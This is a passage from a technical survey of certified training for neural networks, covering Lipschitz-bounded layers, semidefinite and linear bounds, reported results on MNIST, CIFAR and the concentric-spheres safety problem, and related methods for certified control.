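Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed LipSDP-Network, a variant they described as the most accurate. It adds a constraint for every pair of units, on the grounds that all units apply the same activation function. The slope limits hold between two units at a single network input, meaning that the difference between their outputs is between 0 and 1 times the difference between their inputs. But LipSDP compares two network inputs, so its constraints must describe how each unit's input and output change from one to the other. LipSDP-Network assumes that the difference between two units' output changes is also between 0 and 1 times the difference between their input changes.

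*Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) showed that this is false. Suppose the input of one ReLU rises from −1.5 to 0 and the input of another rises from 0 to 1. The first input rises more, but its output stays at zero because the change is on the flat part of the activation function. The second output rises by 1 because the change is on the slope.

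The error can produce an invalid certificate. Pauli and colleagues built a network with two tanh units that approximates the cosine between $-π/2$ and $π/2$, so its Lipschitz constant is about 1. Both units have the same input weight, and their output weights are −1 and 1. The false constraint implies that the two units' outputs always change by the same amount, so their contributions cancel and the network appears constant. LipSDP-Network therefore accepts any positive $L$. The variants with only a diagonal $T$ are unaffected, and all the training methods below use them.

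### Alternating between gradient steps and an SDP

During training the weights are unknown too, and the condition is no longer linear. It contains $V^\top V$ and the product $TW$. A standard rearrangement, the Schur complement, removes the first difficulty by giving $V$ its own block:

$$\begin{bmatrix} -L^2 I & W^\top T & 0 \\ TW & -2T & V^\top \\ 0 & V & -I \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0.$$

Pauli and colleagues remove the second by holding $T$ fixed. The condition is then a linear matrix inequality (LMI), in which the matrix depends linearly on the unknowns $L^2$, $W$ and $V$. They take $T$ from a LipSDP calculation on a network already trained in the ordinary way. The fixed $T$ becomes less suitable as the weights change, so the method can overestimate $L$ and restrict the network more than necessary.

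Their training scheme uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits the problem between two copies of the weights. Gradient steps update the first copy to reduce the classification loss plus a penalty for differing from the second. Solving an SDP then updates the second copy so that it satisfies the LMI and stays close to the first. A third step updates multipliers that push the copies together, and the cycle repeats.

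One version of the scheme adds $μL^2$ to the objective, so that the SDP also lowers the Lipschitz bound. The other fixes $L$ at a chosen value, so the second copy satisfies the limit after every SDP step, even if training stops early. However, only the first copy is fitted directly to the data. ADMM has no convergence guarantee here because the classification loss is not convex.

### A barrier in place of the SDP

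Pauli, Funcke and colleagues (2022), in *Neural network training under semidefinite constraints*, removed the SDP from the training loop. They flip the sign of the matrix above so that the condition becomes $M \succeq 0$, and minimize

$$\text{loss} - \rho \log\det M .$$

The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues. As the weights approach the edge of the permitted set, the smallest eigenvalue goes to zero and the second term grows without bound. Small gradient steps therefore tend to keep the weights inside the set if training starts there. Starting inside is easy because sufficiently small weights satisfy any positive limit on $L$.

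The gradient of $\log\det M$ is the inverse of $M$, and computing the full inverse would be slow for a large matrix. But each layer interacts only with its neighbours, so $M$ has nonzero blocks only on the diagonal and next to it. A Cholesky factorization, which writes $M$ as a lower triangular matrix times its transpose, can then be done as a sequence of small factorizations. The gradient needs only the blocks of the inverse that match the nonzero blocks of $M$, and these can be computed from the same factors. The factorization also checks the constraint without extra computation, since it succeeds exactly when $M$ is positive definite.

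The barrier method never calls an SDP solver, so the condition does not have to be linear, and the optimizer can adjust $T$ together with the weights.

### Results on small networks

Both papers trained networks with two hidden layers of 10 tanh units on a two-dimensional problem with three classes. For MNIST, they shrank the images to 14 by 14 pixels. The 2020 paper's MNIST network had one hidden layer of 50 units, and the 2022 paper's had two, with 100 and 30 units. The 2022 paper limited $L$ to 50 for the two-dimensional problem and 20 for MNIST. The table gives training time as a multiple of ordinary training time.

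| Problem and method | Accuracy | Bound on $L$ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *2020 paper* | | | |
| 2D, ordinary | 88.7% | 242 | 1 |
| 2D, weight decay | 86.1% | 69.5 | 1.3 |
| 2D, ADMM | 90.6% | 67.2 | 42 |
| MNIST, ordinary | 96.7% | 96.6 | 1 |
| MNIST, weight decay | 90.6% | 9.5 | 1.0 |
| MNIST, ADMM | 96.5% | 8.7 | 45 |
| *2022 paper* | | | |
| 2D, ordinary | 86.8% | 10,780 | 1 |
| 2D, ADMM | 85.1% | 46.1 | 79 |
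| 2D, barrier, $T$ fixed | 90.4% | 48.0 | 1.3 |
| 2D, barrier, $T$ trained | 90.3% | 43.9 | 1.2 |
| MNIST, ordinary | 97.8% | 597 | 1 |
| MNIST, barrier, $T$ trained | 98.2% | 16.7 | 1.7 |
| MNIST, ADMM | 88.3% | 7.8 | 104 |

On MNIST, ADMM reduced the Lipschitz bound by a factor of eleven with almost no loss of accuracy, while weight decay lost six points of accuracy to reach a similar bound. But training with ADMM took 43 minutes instead of one. The barrier method less than doubled the training time. It was also more accurate than ADMM on MNIST, but this difference is hard to interpret because the ADMM network had a bound less than half as large, and a smaller bound usually lowers accuracy.

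Neither paper reports certified accuracy. The 2020 paper tested its MNIST networks with random noise, which is much weaker than an adversarial attack. A rough calculation suggests that the guarantees are weak at the perturbation size used for the 2018 networks. If each of the 196 pixels changes by 0.1, the change has Euclidean length 1.4. With $L = 8.74$, the correct class then needs a lead of about 17.3 to be certified, which corresponds to predicted odds of about 30 million to one, so the bound probably certifies few images at this size.

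Pauli and colleagues also applied the barrier to an image generator trained against a second network whose Lipschitz constant must be at most 1. Each training run took 2.4 times as long as with weight clipping, the simplest way to enforce this limit. Clipping held the second network's constant below 0.01, far under the limit of 1. With a popular gradient penalty, the upper bound on the constant was above 1,000.

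### Layers that satisfy the condition by construction

A further step is to parameterize the layers so that they satisfy the semidefinite condition for all values of the trainable parameters. Ordinary gradient descent can then train the network without a solver, a barrier or a feasibility check.

Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, do this one layer at a time. Their layer adds a correction to its input:

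$$h(x) = x - 2W^\top T^{-1}\sigma(Wx + b), \qquad \text{with } T \text{ diagonal and } WW^\top \preceq T.$$

Its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The proof expands the squared distance between two outputs, uses $WW^\top \preceq T$ on the last term, and then applies the slope inequality with multipliers $T^{-1}$:

$$\|\Delta h\|^2 \;\le\; \|\Delta x\|^2 - 4\,\Delta z^\top T^{-1}(W\Delta x - \Delta z) \;\le\; \|\Delta x\|^2 .$$

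With a single unit and $W = T = 1$, the layer computes $x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = -|x|$. Bounding the two terms separately would give a Lipschitz bound of 3.

Finding the best $T$ would still be an SDP, but a simple formula gives a valid one. Set each diagonal entry to

$$T_{ii} = \sum_j \big|(WW^\top)_{ij}\big|\,\frac{q_j}{q_i},$$

where the positive numbers $q_i$ are trainable. By a classical result on eigenvalues, the Gershgorin circle theorem, $T - WW^\top$ then has no negative eigenvalues. Several earlier designs correspond to other choices of $T$. Setting it to the squared norm of $W$ times the identity, for example, gives the convex potential layer of 2022. Araujo and colleagues call their own version SDP-based Lipschitz layers (SLL).

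A chain of such layers has a constant of at most 1, but this bound can be loose because it ignores how neighbouring layers interact. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (Wang and Manchester, 2023) uses the LipSDP condition for the whole network. A matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when it equals $PP^\top$ for some $P$, so the method trains the entries of $P$ and computes the network's weights from them. $PP^\top$ must have the pattern of the LipSDP matrix, with diagonal matrices in its diagonal blocks and zeros between layers that are not neighbours. Giving $P$ only two diagonals of blocks produces the zeros. Building those blocks from orthogonal matrices makes the diagonal blocks of $PP^\top$ diagonal. The Cayley transform generates these orthogonal matrices from unconstrained numbers.

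Wang and Manchester prove that their parameterization covers exactly the networks that satisfy LipSDP with a diagonal $T$. Individual layers can have norms above 1 as long as the whole network stays within the limit. They fitted networks to a square wave, which jumps between 0 and 1, so a close fit requires steep slopes. In one network with a limit of 1, the product of the layer norms was 65.9, while the steepest slope found was 99.9% of the limit. With a limit of 10, the steepest slope found in their network was 94% of the limit, compared with 68% for SLL and 65% for orthogonal layers.

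### Certified accuracy on larger image sets

These constructions made certification practical on networks with tens or hundreds of millions of parameters. The table shows clean accuracy, followed by certified accuracy at three ℓ2 radii, as percentages from results published in 2023 or earlier. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and Tiny ImageNet has 200. AOL stands for almost-orthogonal layers, an earlier design that also rescales the weights by a formula. "Sandwich" is Wang and Manchester's layer.

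| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CIFAR-10* | | | | |
| Convex potential layers | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| AOL | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL, corrected | 73.2 | 64.6 | 55.8 | 47.3 |
| *CIFAR-100* | | | | |
| AOL | 43.7 | 33.7 | 26.3 | 20.7 |
| SLL, corrected | 47.6 | 36.5 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| Sandwich | 46.3 | 35.3 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| *Tiny ImageNet* | | | | |
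| Local Lipschitz bound | 36.9 | 23.4 | 12.7 | 6.1 |
| Sandwich | 33.4 | 24.7 | 18.1 | 13.4 |

The SLL rows show corrected figures because the first published ones were wrong. A guarantee by construction holds only if the code matches the formula exactly, and the SLL code added $10^{-6}$ to $q_i$ in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the layers no longer had a guaranteed Lipschitz constant of 1. Kai Hu and colleagues found the error. After the correction, SLL's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 1 fell from 27.3% to 21.5%, and AOL now does better than SLL at the two larger radii in the table.

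Network size also affects the comparison. The SLL networks in the table use the "X-Large" design with 236 million parameters, while the sandwich network for CIFAR-100 has 26 million. A smaller SLL network with 41 million parameters performs about as well as the sandwich network. On CIFAR-10, the largest SLL network took 105 seconds per pass through the data, or about 29 hours for all 1,000 passes.

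The ℓ2 results also give a usable ℓ∞ guarantee when the perturbation is small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so converting an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius divides it by √3,072, or about 55. An ℓ2 radius of 108/255 therefore covers ℓ∞ changes of up to 1.95/255, and the SLL network's certified accuracy at that size is at least 47.3%. Dathathri and colleagues certified 46.0% at 2/255 on an adversarially trained network with similar clean accuracy, using an SDP for each image. The SLL network is much larger, but it reaches this level even though the conversion greatly reduces its certified radius.

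### Recent work on the training problem

ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, return to numerical training and propose two methods. The first, Lip-Loop, rewrites the network in new variables so that the LipSDP condition becomes linear even when $T$ is free. It still alternates between gradient steps and an SDP, and the equation that ties the new variables to the weights is not convex. On MNIST it reached a bound of 9.8 with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 13.2 and 96.3% for the 2020 ADMM method in the same tests.

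The second method, RS-LMI, is meant for large networks. It gives each layer its own condition and multiplies the resulting constants, which yields the product of the layers' norms. The letter presents this product as equal to the LipSDP bound, but they differ in the $|x|$ example, where LipSDP gives 1 and the product is 2. To save computation, RS-LMI checks each layer only in a few random directions, so ul Abdeen and colleagues claim the bound only with high probability. The directions stay fixed during training, and a layer could grow in directions that are not checked. Computing the exact norms after training would remove this doubt.

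RS-LMI trained a CIFAR-10 network to 83.1% accuracy with a bound of 13.6 in only 18 minutes. It used 0.24 gigabytes of memory, while an eigenvalue-based version of LipSDP needed 60 gigabytes. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the bound was about 65,000. Certifying an image at radius 36/255 would require a lead of about 13,000, so this bound is vacuous in practice. The letter reports no certified accuracy for any of its networks.

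*Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (Yin and Lesage-Landry, June 2026) addresses the lack of convergence guarantees for shallow networks. The method starts from a trained ReLU network with one hidden layer and a single numerical output. It fixes the output weights, the matrix $T$, and which units are on for each training example. Each ReLU is then linear on the training data, and minimizing the squared error plus a multiple of $L^2$ becomes a convex problem that a solver can solve exactly. The method alternates between solving this problem and recomputing $T$. The objective can never rise, because the previous network is always a permitted solution.

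In tests with 100 hidden units on five regression problems, this lowered the objective by 4% to 7% on average compared with ADMM. The result depends on the starting network's on-off patterns. When Yin and Lesage-Landry kept only a random half of them, the objective was worse than ADMM's on every problem, and about twice as high on two. They measured robustness with PGD attacks, and their networks had the lowest median error at every attack strength on only some of the datasets. For regression, though, the Lipschitz bound is itself a certificate, since an input change of length ε changes the prediction by at most $Lε$.

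### A global constant or a bound for each input

A global Lipschitz constant has the same weakness as the gradient SDP bound. It must cover slopes far from any real image, and it is no smaller for an image around which the network is almost flat.

The SDP-CROWN tests suggest how large the loss is. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, SDP-CROWN's per-image bound certified 16 percentage points more images than the product of norms, even though Chiu and colleagues had retrained the network to have a small Lipschitz constant. LipSDP would probably certify a number between the two, but the network is too large for it.

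For networks built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy widens as the radius grows. Araujo and colleagues attacked their largest CIFAR-10 network with AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks. The network kept 70.3% accuracy at radius 36/255 and 39.4% at radius 1, compared with corrected certified accuracies of 64.6% and 21.5%. Some of the gap may come from adversarial examples that the attacks missed.

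In principle, relying on a global Lipschitz constant need not reduce robustness. Suppose images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, and let each class's score be minus the distance to its nearest image. The difference between two scores changes by at most twice the length of a perturbation, and the correct class leads by at least $2r$ on every image, so this classifier is certifiably robust at any radius below $r$. However, it would not generalize well, and so far, training networks to have a small constant has reduced their accuracy on new images. On CIFAR-100, Wang and Manchester reached 57.5% clean accuracy with a network tuned for robustness to attacks, but 46.3% with the one they certified, though the second network was also smaller.

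The Tiny ImageNet rows in the table compare training with a global constant to training with a bound computed per image. The local method, by Yujia Huang and colleagues, has higher clean accuracy, but the sandwich network has higher certified accuracy at all three radii, and more than twice as high at the largest. Certification is also faster with a global constant. Araujo and colleagues needed 8 seconds to certify the whole Tiny ImageNet validation set with SLL, compared with 41 minutes for the local method on the same four GPUs.

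## Training for a guarantee over a whole input region

A limit on the Lipschitz constant holds for every input, but it only controls how fast the output can change. Safe control usually requires a specific inequality to hold at every state in a region. For example, a common way to prove that a controller is stable is to find a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function that must decrease at every state until the system reaches its target. If a neural network computes this function, the proof has to cover the network's output over the whole region, which is far too large to treat as a small perturbation ball around one point.

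Soletskyi and Dalrymple (2024) studied a simpler version of this problem in *Training Safe Neural Networks with Global SDP Bounds*. They trained a classifier with two hidden layers so that the ReLU SDP bound proves its output is non-positive on an entire ball. The bound needs only one set of dual variables here because there is one region and one output. On MNIST, it needs too many sets to be practical for training.

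### Two concentric spheres

The data come from Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Half of the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The network has a single output $f(x)$, which should be negative on the inner sphere and positive on the outer one. Soletskyi and Dalrymple require that

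$$\max_{\|x\|_2 \le 1} f(x) \le 0 .$$

If an output of zero counts as "inner", a network with this property never misclassifies an inner point, so its recall on that class is perfect.

Random testing can't establish such a property. Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network in 500 dimensions and found no errors on 20 million random points. An attack restricted to the spheres still found errors, on average 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

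The SDP can't give the same guarantee for the outer class. On the outer sphere, the relaxation fixes only the total squared length of the input, at 1.69. Any point inside that sphere, together with the hidden values it produces, can meet this constraint if the missing squared length is added to the diagonal of the matrix block for products of two inputs. The matrix still has no negative eigenvalues, and no ReLU constraint involves that block, so the interior point is feasible for the relaxation. Any bound the SDP proves on the outer sphere therefore holds on the whole ball inside it. If the SDP proved $f$ positive on the outer sphere, it would also prove $f$ positive on the inner one, which contradicts the safety property.

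Cutting the outer sphere into pieces would avoid this problem in principle. But a convex piece that stays clear of the inner ball can cover at most a cap extending about 40° from its centre. Five such pieces are enough in two dimensions, whereas the proof would need more than 400 million in 40 dimensions, because each cap covers only about two billionths of the sphere.

### How the bounds grow with dimension

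Soletskyi and Dalrymple argue for SDPs by comparing how fast different bounds grow. They analyse random networks in which the input dimension $d$ and the number $h$ of hidden units per layer grow in proportion. The weights of a layer with $a$ inputs are drawn uniformly between $-1/\sqrt a$ and $1/\sqrt a$.

For the linear bound, take one hidden layer without biases and let each input vary between $-ε$ and $ε$. The input to each hidden unit can then range over about $\pm ε\sqrt d/2$. When the network's input is zero, the upper line of the triangle relaxation allows the unit an output of half that limit, $ε\sqrt d/4$. The positive output weights add up to about $\sqrt h/4$, and the relaxation lets all the units with positive weights reach their upper lines together. The bound is therefore at least about

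$$\frac{\sqrt h}{4}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt d}{4} = \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{dh}}{16},$$

which grows like $εd$.

The proof for the SDP adapts an argument that Raghunathan and colleagues used for one hidden layer. It works back through the layers to show that the bound is at most the product of the layers' norms times $\sqrt{\operatorname{tr} P_{xx}}$, plus terms for the biases, where $\operatorname{tr} P_{xx}$ is the total squared length of the relaxed inputs. For random weights, the norms approach constants. In an ℓ2 ball, the total squared length is at most $ε^2$, which gives a bound of order $1 + ε$ at any dimension. In an ℓ∞ ball, each of the $d$ inputs can contribute $ε^2$, so the bound is of order $ε\sqrt d$.

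This theorem is weaker support for SDPs than it looks. A ReLU never lengthens a vector, so multiplying the layers' norms gives the same upper bound without an SDP. The theorem shows only that the SDP is at least as good as this simplest Lipschitz bound.

The theorem on linear bounds is also too pessimistic for ℓ2, where it states the same $εd$ growth because its proof first encloses the ball in a box. A linear method can directly compute the exact range of a hidden unit over the ball, which is $ε$ times the length of the unit's weight vector, or about $ε/\sqrt3$. With these ranges, the same argument gives $ε\sqrt h/(8\sqrt3)$, which grows only like $ε\sqrt d$. For 40 inputs, 120 hidden units and $ε = 1$, this is 0.8 instead of 4.3. The SDP's advantage still grows like $\sqrt d$ in both norms.

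### Measured gaps

Soletskyi and Dalrymple also measured the looseness directly, as the difference between a bound and the highest output PGD found. They compared the SDP with α-CROWN, which tunes the slopes of CROWN's linear bounds. The networks had $h = 3d$ and were either random or trained to about 95% accuracy. The region had radius 1 in the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm.

α-CROWN's gap was about ten times the SDP's in almost all cases. The SDP's gap hardly grew with the dimension $d$ for ℓ2 and grew more slowly than $d$ for ℓ∞. Both gaps were much wider on trained networks than on random ones, and the theorems cover only the random ones.

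The researchers also tested whether four complete verifiers, which combine branching with bounds that need less computation, could match the SDP bound on random networks over the ℓ∞ ball. All four began to have difficulty at around 10 inputs and 20 hidden units. Soletskyi and Dalrymple conjecture that this is a fundamental limit of combining branching with easily computed linear bounds, and they doubt that replacing α-CROWN with another linear bound would change the result.

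SDP-CROWN gives a reason to question this for ℓ2. Chiu and colleagues prove that the constant term of its linear bound is essentially the best possible for a layer of ReLUs over a ball centred at zero. The region in the spheres problem is such a ball, although they didn't test these networks.

### The training loop

The training problem is to minimize the classification loss while an SDP proves the safety property. Let θ be the network's weights and $y$ the dual variables, one for each constraint of the SDP. Weak duality gives an upper bound $b(y, θ)$ on the network's output, which is valid if a certain matrix $M(y, θ)$ has no negative eigenvalues. The problem becomes

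$$\min_{\theta,\,y,\,S}\; \text{loss}(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad b(y,\theta) \le 0,\qquad M(y,\theta) = S,\qquad S \succeq 0 .$$

Soletskyi and Dalrymple solve it with ADMM, the alternating method that Pauli and colleagues used for Lipschitz limits. The method adds a penalty and a multiplier for each constraint to the loss, then repeats these steps:

1. Solve a linear system for the best $y$, with everything else fixed.
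2. Combine $M$ with its current multiplier, a matrix $X$. Find the eigenvalues of the result and set the negative ones to zero. This projects it onto the cone of positive semidefinite matrices and gives the new $S$.
3. Adjust $X$ in proportion to the remaining difference between $M$ and $S$.
4. If that difference exceeds a tolerance δ, go back to step 1 without changing the weights.
5. Update the multiplier for the safety constraint $b \le 0$.
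6. Take one gradient step on the weights, rebuild $b$ and $M$, and return to step 1.

$X$ approximates the solution of the relaxed maximization up to a scale factor, so it describes the current worst case in the ball. The gradient step changes the weights to lower the network's output there. The leading eigenvector has the same role in the 2018 training method.

Each pass through the matrix steps takes time proportional to the cube of the matrix's size, mainly because of the linear algebra in steps 1 and 2. For the largest network, with 40 inputs and two layers of 120 hidden units, the matrix has 281 rows before adding the slack variables that turn inequalities into equations.

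During training, the bound is only approximately valid, because $M$ and $S$ may differ by up to δ. Soletskyi and Dalrymple therefore recompute the SDP bound with a general-purpose solver after training, and the recomputed bound provides the guarantee. The 2018 objective gives a valid bound even during training, because its eigenvalue term corrects for any choice of dual variables.

They report that the tolerance δ is the only critically important setting. If δ is too large, the estimated bound stops following the true SDP bound and the finished network is unsafe. If δ is too small, the algorithm spends its iterations on the dual variables and barely updates the weights. A weak penalty on the safety constraint worked better, especially for larger networks, because a strong one pushes the output towards zero from the start.

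### Results on the spheres

The table shows the most accurate safe network at each size. All times are in seconds on one laptop chip. α,β-CROWN adds branch and bound to α-CROWN.

| Inputs | Hidden units per layer | Accuracy | Training | SDP verification | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 0.918 | 35 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 21 | 0.953 | 19 | 0.6 | 14.3 |
| 8 | 24 | 0.934 | 22 | 3 | 106 |
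| 9 | 27 | 0.930 | 22 | 2.4 | 508 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.969 | 48 | 2.4 | 7,484 |
| 15 | 45 | 0.914 | 64 | 13 | Timed out |
| 20 | 60 | 0.930 | 206 | 10.4 | Timed out |
| 40 | 120 | 0.918 | 1,209 | 163 | Timed out |

Every network is guaranteed to classify all inner points correctly, so any errors are on outer points. With balanced classes, an accuracy of 0.918 means the network classifies $2 \times 0.918 - 1$, or about 84%, of outer points correctly and mislabels the other 16% as inner. A network that always outputs −1 would also satisfy the safety property, but its accuracy would be 0.5, so the guarantee is only useful together with the accuracy.

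Accuracy does not clearly decline as the dimension grows, but the estimates are rough. All eight figures match multiples of 1/256, which suggests that each comes from 256 test points. The standard error would then be between one and two percentage points. Picking the best run at each size may also bias the figures upwards.

A network written by hand does about as well at the largest size:

$$f(x) = |x_1| + \dots + |x_d| - \sqrt d .$$

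The function $f$ needs only two ReLUs per input. The absolute values of the entries of a vector of length at most 1 sum to at most $\sqrt d$, so the safety property holds. With 40 inputs, $f$ is positive on about 85% of the outer sphere, so its overall accuracy is about 0.92. With 10 inputs, its accuracy is only about 0.9, compared with 0.969 for the trained network. Training therefore found a clearly better solution at 10 inputs but not at 40.

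Training for the guarantee also seems to reduce accuracy. Gilmer and colleagues' attack found no errors on ordinarily trained ReLU networks with fewer than 100 inputs, although those networks were larger and the attack could have missed some errors. Soletskyi and Dalrymple report that when an ordinary classifier becomes both perfect and safe, its weights are so large that neither the SDP nor α-CROWN can verify it.

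α,β-CROWN's timeouts are weaker evidence than they seem, because every network in the table was trained to suit the SDP. The SDP-trained MNIST network of 2018 was also slow to verify with an exact solver, while a network trained in another way was fast. Soletskyi and Dalrymple didn't train networks on a linear bound for the same problem, so the table doesn't show whether a cheaper method could have produced a verifiable network with 40 inputs.

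### The ℓ∞ version

The ℓ∞ version replaces the spheres with the surfaces of two boxes with side lengths 2 and 2.6. The safety property covers the whole inner box. Accuracy fell quickly, even though the researchers ran the algorithm much longer than the ℓ2 version needed.

| Inputs | Overall accuracy | Outer class correct, if classes are balanced and inner recall is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.986 | 97% |
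| 3 | 0.881 | 76% |
| 4 | 0.825 | 65% |
| 5 | 0.617 | 23% |

Soletskyi and Dalrymple suspect that the SDP bound is too imprecise here to guide training. In the ℓ2 relaxation, the squared lengths of the input vectors sum to 1, but in the ℓ∞ relaxation each vector can have length 1, so every extra input allows more impossible combinations. They suggest using tighter relaxations based on sums of squares, or combining the SDP with branch and bound.

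This is a serious restriction for control, where safe regions often come from separate limits on each variable, such as position and speed.

### How far the result extends

The spheres are a convenient test because the right answer is known, but they are unusually simple. Gilmer and colleagues solved the problem in 500 dimensions with a network whose hidden units square their inputs. This network's decision boundary is an ellipsoid, and one eigenvalue calculation shows whether it lies between the two spheres. With unlimited training data it did, which guarantees that the network classifies every point on both spheres correctly. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from using ReLUs rather than from the number of dimensions.

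The largest SDP-trained network has about 20,000 parameters. If training time grew with the cube of network size, training on MNIST-sized inputs of 784 pixels would take about 105 days on the same chip, even without extra iterations. The measured growth was slower than cubic, with each iteration taking about four times as long with 40 inputs as with 20. The paper lists 120 hidden units per layer for the 40-input network in its main results but 60 in its list of best settings, and some iteration counts also differ.

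### Towards safe control

Soletskyi and Dalrymple propose training a controller and its Lyapunov function together under SDP bounds, but they don't seem to have published this extension. They contrast their 40 inputs with the six-dimensional quadrotor, the largest system in an earlier paper on SDP-based control. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a control certificate must also account for how the system moves under the controller.

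*Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Yin, Seiler and colleagues, 2020) had already used semidefinite conditions to train controllers. It trained networks to copy an expert controller for linear systems, with an inverted pendulum, an aircraft and a road vehicle as examples. The Lyapunov function is a quadratic form $x^\top P x$, and an LMI ensures that it falls at every step. Two lines through the origin bound each activation function, and these bounds are much tighter over a limited range of states than over all states. This gives an ellipsoid of starting states from which the system provably reaches its target. Training improves the imitation and enlarges the ellipsoid at the same time. The method sets all the network's biases to zero to keep the target fixed.

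ul Abdeen, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Neural Networks under Input-Output Specifications*, came closer to the spheres problem. They used an SDP to find network weights directly, so that every point in a given input ellipsoid maps into a chosen output ellipsoid. Their examples have two inputs and five or ten hidden units, and the SDP only searches for a network that meets the specification, with no classification loss to minimize.

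Biazetto, Fiacchini and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of condition in *Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for Boundary Control of Reaction–Diffusion PDEs*. They train a network to control an unstable process spread along a line by acting at one end. The state of the process has infinitely many dimensions, so their LMIs cover a finite set of modes, including all the unstable ones, and an extra term in the Lyapunov function accounts for the rest. The network runs about a thousand times faster than the controller it imitates. Like Soletskyi and Dalrymple, they recompute the certificate for the finished network, because convergence of the training algorithm doesn't guarantee stability.

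Other methods pursue guarantees over whole regions without SDPs. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (Chung and Kousik, 2025) computes the exact set of outputs for an input region, which doesn't have to be convex. It trains on a linear relaxation and then checks safety with an exact mixed-integer solver. The method removes the obstacle that rules out a guarantee for the outer sphere, at least for regions with flat sides. In the paper's scaling tests, a network with two inputs and 240 hidden units took about 48 seconds to train.

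In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) train controllers and certificates for systems with random disturbances. They divide the state space into cells, compute interval bounds on each cell and minimize the total violation. When the total violation reaches zero, the certificate holds everywhere. The number of cells grows exponentially with dimension, as Soletskyi and Dalrymple warned, and the method is practical only up to about five dimensions. For ten-dimensional systems, Kong and colleagues instead train certificates on sampled states, which gives a probabilistic guarantee that allows the conditions to fail on a small part of the state space.

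## Training on interval and linear bounds

Certified training on images usually uses interval bounds, which Kong and colleagues also compute cell by cell for control problems. Interval and linear bounds need so little computation that training can recompute them for every image at every step. They work at any depth and apply directly to convolutional layers, so the networks can be far larger than the SDP-trained network.

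### Wong and Kolter's linear bound

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, turned the triangle relaxation into a training objective. Solving a linear program for every image and wrong class would be too slow, so they rely on weak duality and use a fixed formula, rather than a solver, to choose reasonable dual variables.

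The formula is easy to derive for one hidden layer. Write the margin as $f(x) = v^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$, and suppose the input to unit $k$ ranges from $l_k$ to $u_k$ over the perturbation ball. Give each unit a slope $s_k$, which is 0 if the unit stays off, 1 if it stays on, and $u_k/(u_k - l_k)$ if it can switch. This last value is the slope of the triangle's upper line. Wong and Kolter also use it for the lower bound, with a parallel line through the origin, so a switching unit with input $a$ has an output between $s_k a$ and $s_k(a - l_k)$. Using the upper line where $v_k$ is positive and the lower line where it is negative gives

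$$\max_{x \in B_\varepsilon(\bar x)} f(x) \;\le\; g^\top \bar x + v^\top S b + \varepsilon \|g\|_1 + \sum_{k\ \text{can switch}} s_k\, |l_k|\, \max(v_k, 0), \qquad g = W^\top S v,$$

where $S = \mathrm{diag}(s)$. An ordinary backward pass would compute $g$ if each ReLU multiplied by $s_k$ instead of by 0 or 1.

The term $ε\|g\|_1$ has the same form as the gradient SDP bound, but here the slopes are fixed for each image. The last term adds a separate amount for each unit that can switch, so training on the linear bound favours networks in which few units can switch.

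A network with two hidden units and no biases shows the arithmetic. The image has two pixels with values 0.5 and 0.2, and ε is 0.1. The margin is

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2).$$

The first unit's input ranges from −0.2 to 0.4, so it can be on or off, and its slope is 2/3. The second unit's input ranges from 0.5 to 0.9, so it stays on. This makes $g = (-\tfrac13, -\tfrac73)$, and the bound is −0.633 + 0.267 + 0.133, or about −0.23. The true maximum is −0.3. The linear bound is also negative, so it certifies the image.

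A deeper network needs a range for every hidden unit, and Wong and Kolter compute these ranges layer by layer with the same kind of pass. This step is slow because it takes about one pass for every input dimension and another for every unit that can switch. Their MNIST network, with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100 units, took five hours to train, which they estimate is two to three orders of magnitude longer than ordinary training.

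At ε = 0.1, the MNIST network had a clean error of 1.80%, a PGD error of 4.11% and a certified error of 5.82%. The linear bound can also be nearly exact on a shallow, fully connected network. Wong and Kolter trained one with a single hidden layer of 500 units to recognize human activities from sensor data. At ε = 0.05, its PGD error was 21.52% and its certified error was 21.90%.

Several other groups arrived at the same relaxation under different names. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) lists DeepZ, Fast-Lin and Neurify as equivalent to it.

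### Interval bound propagation

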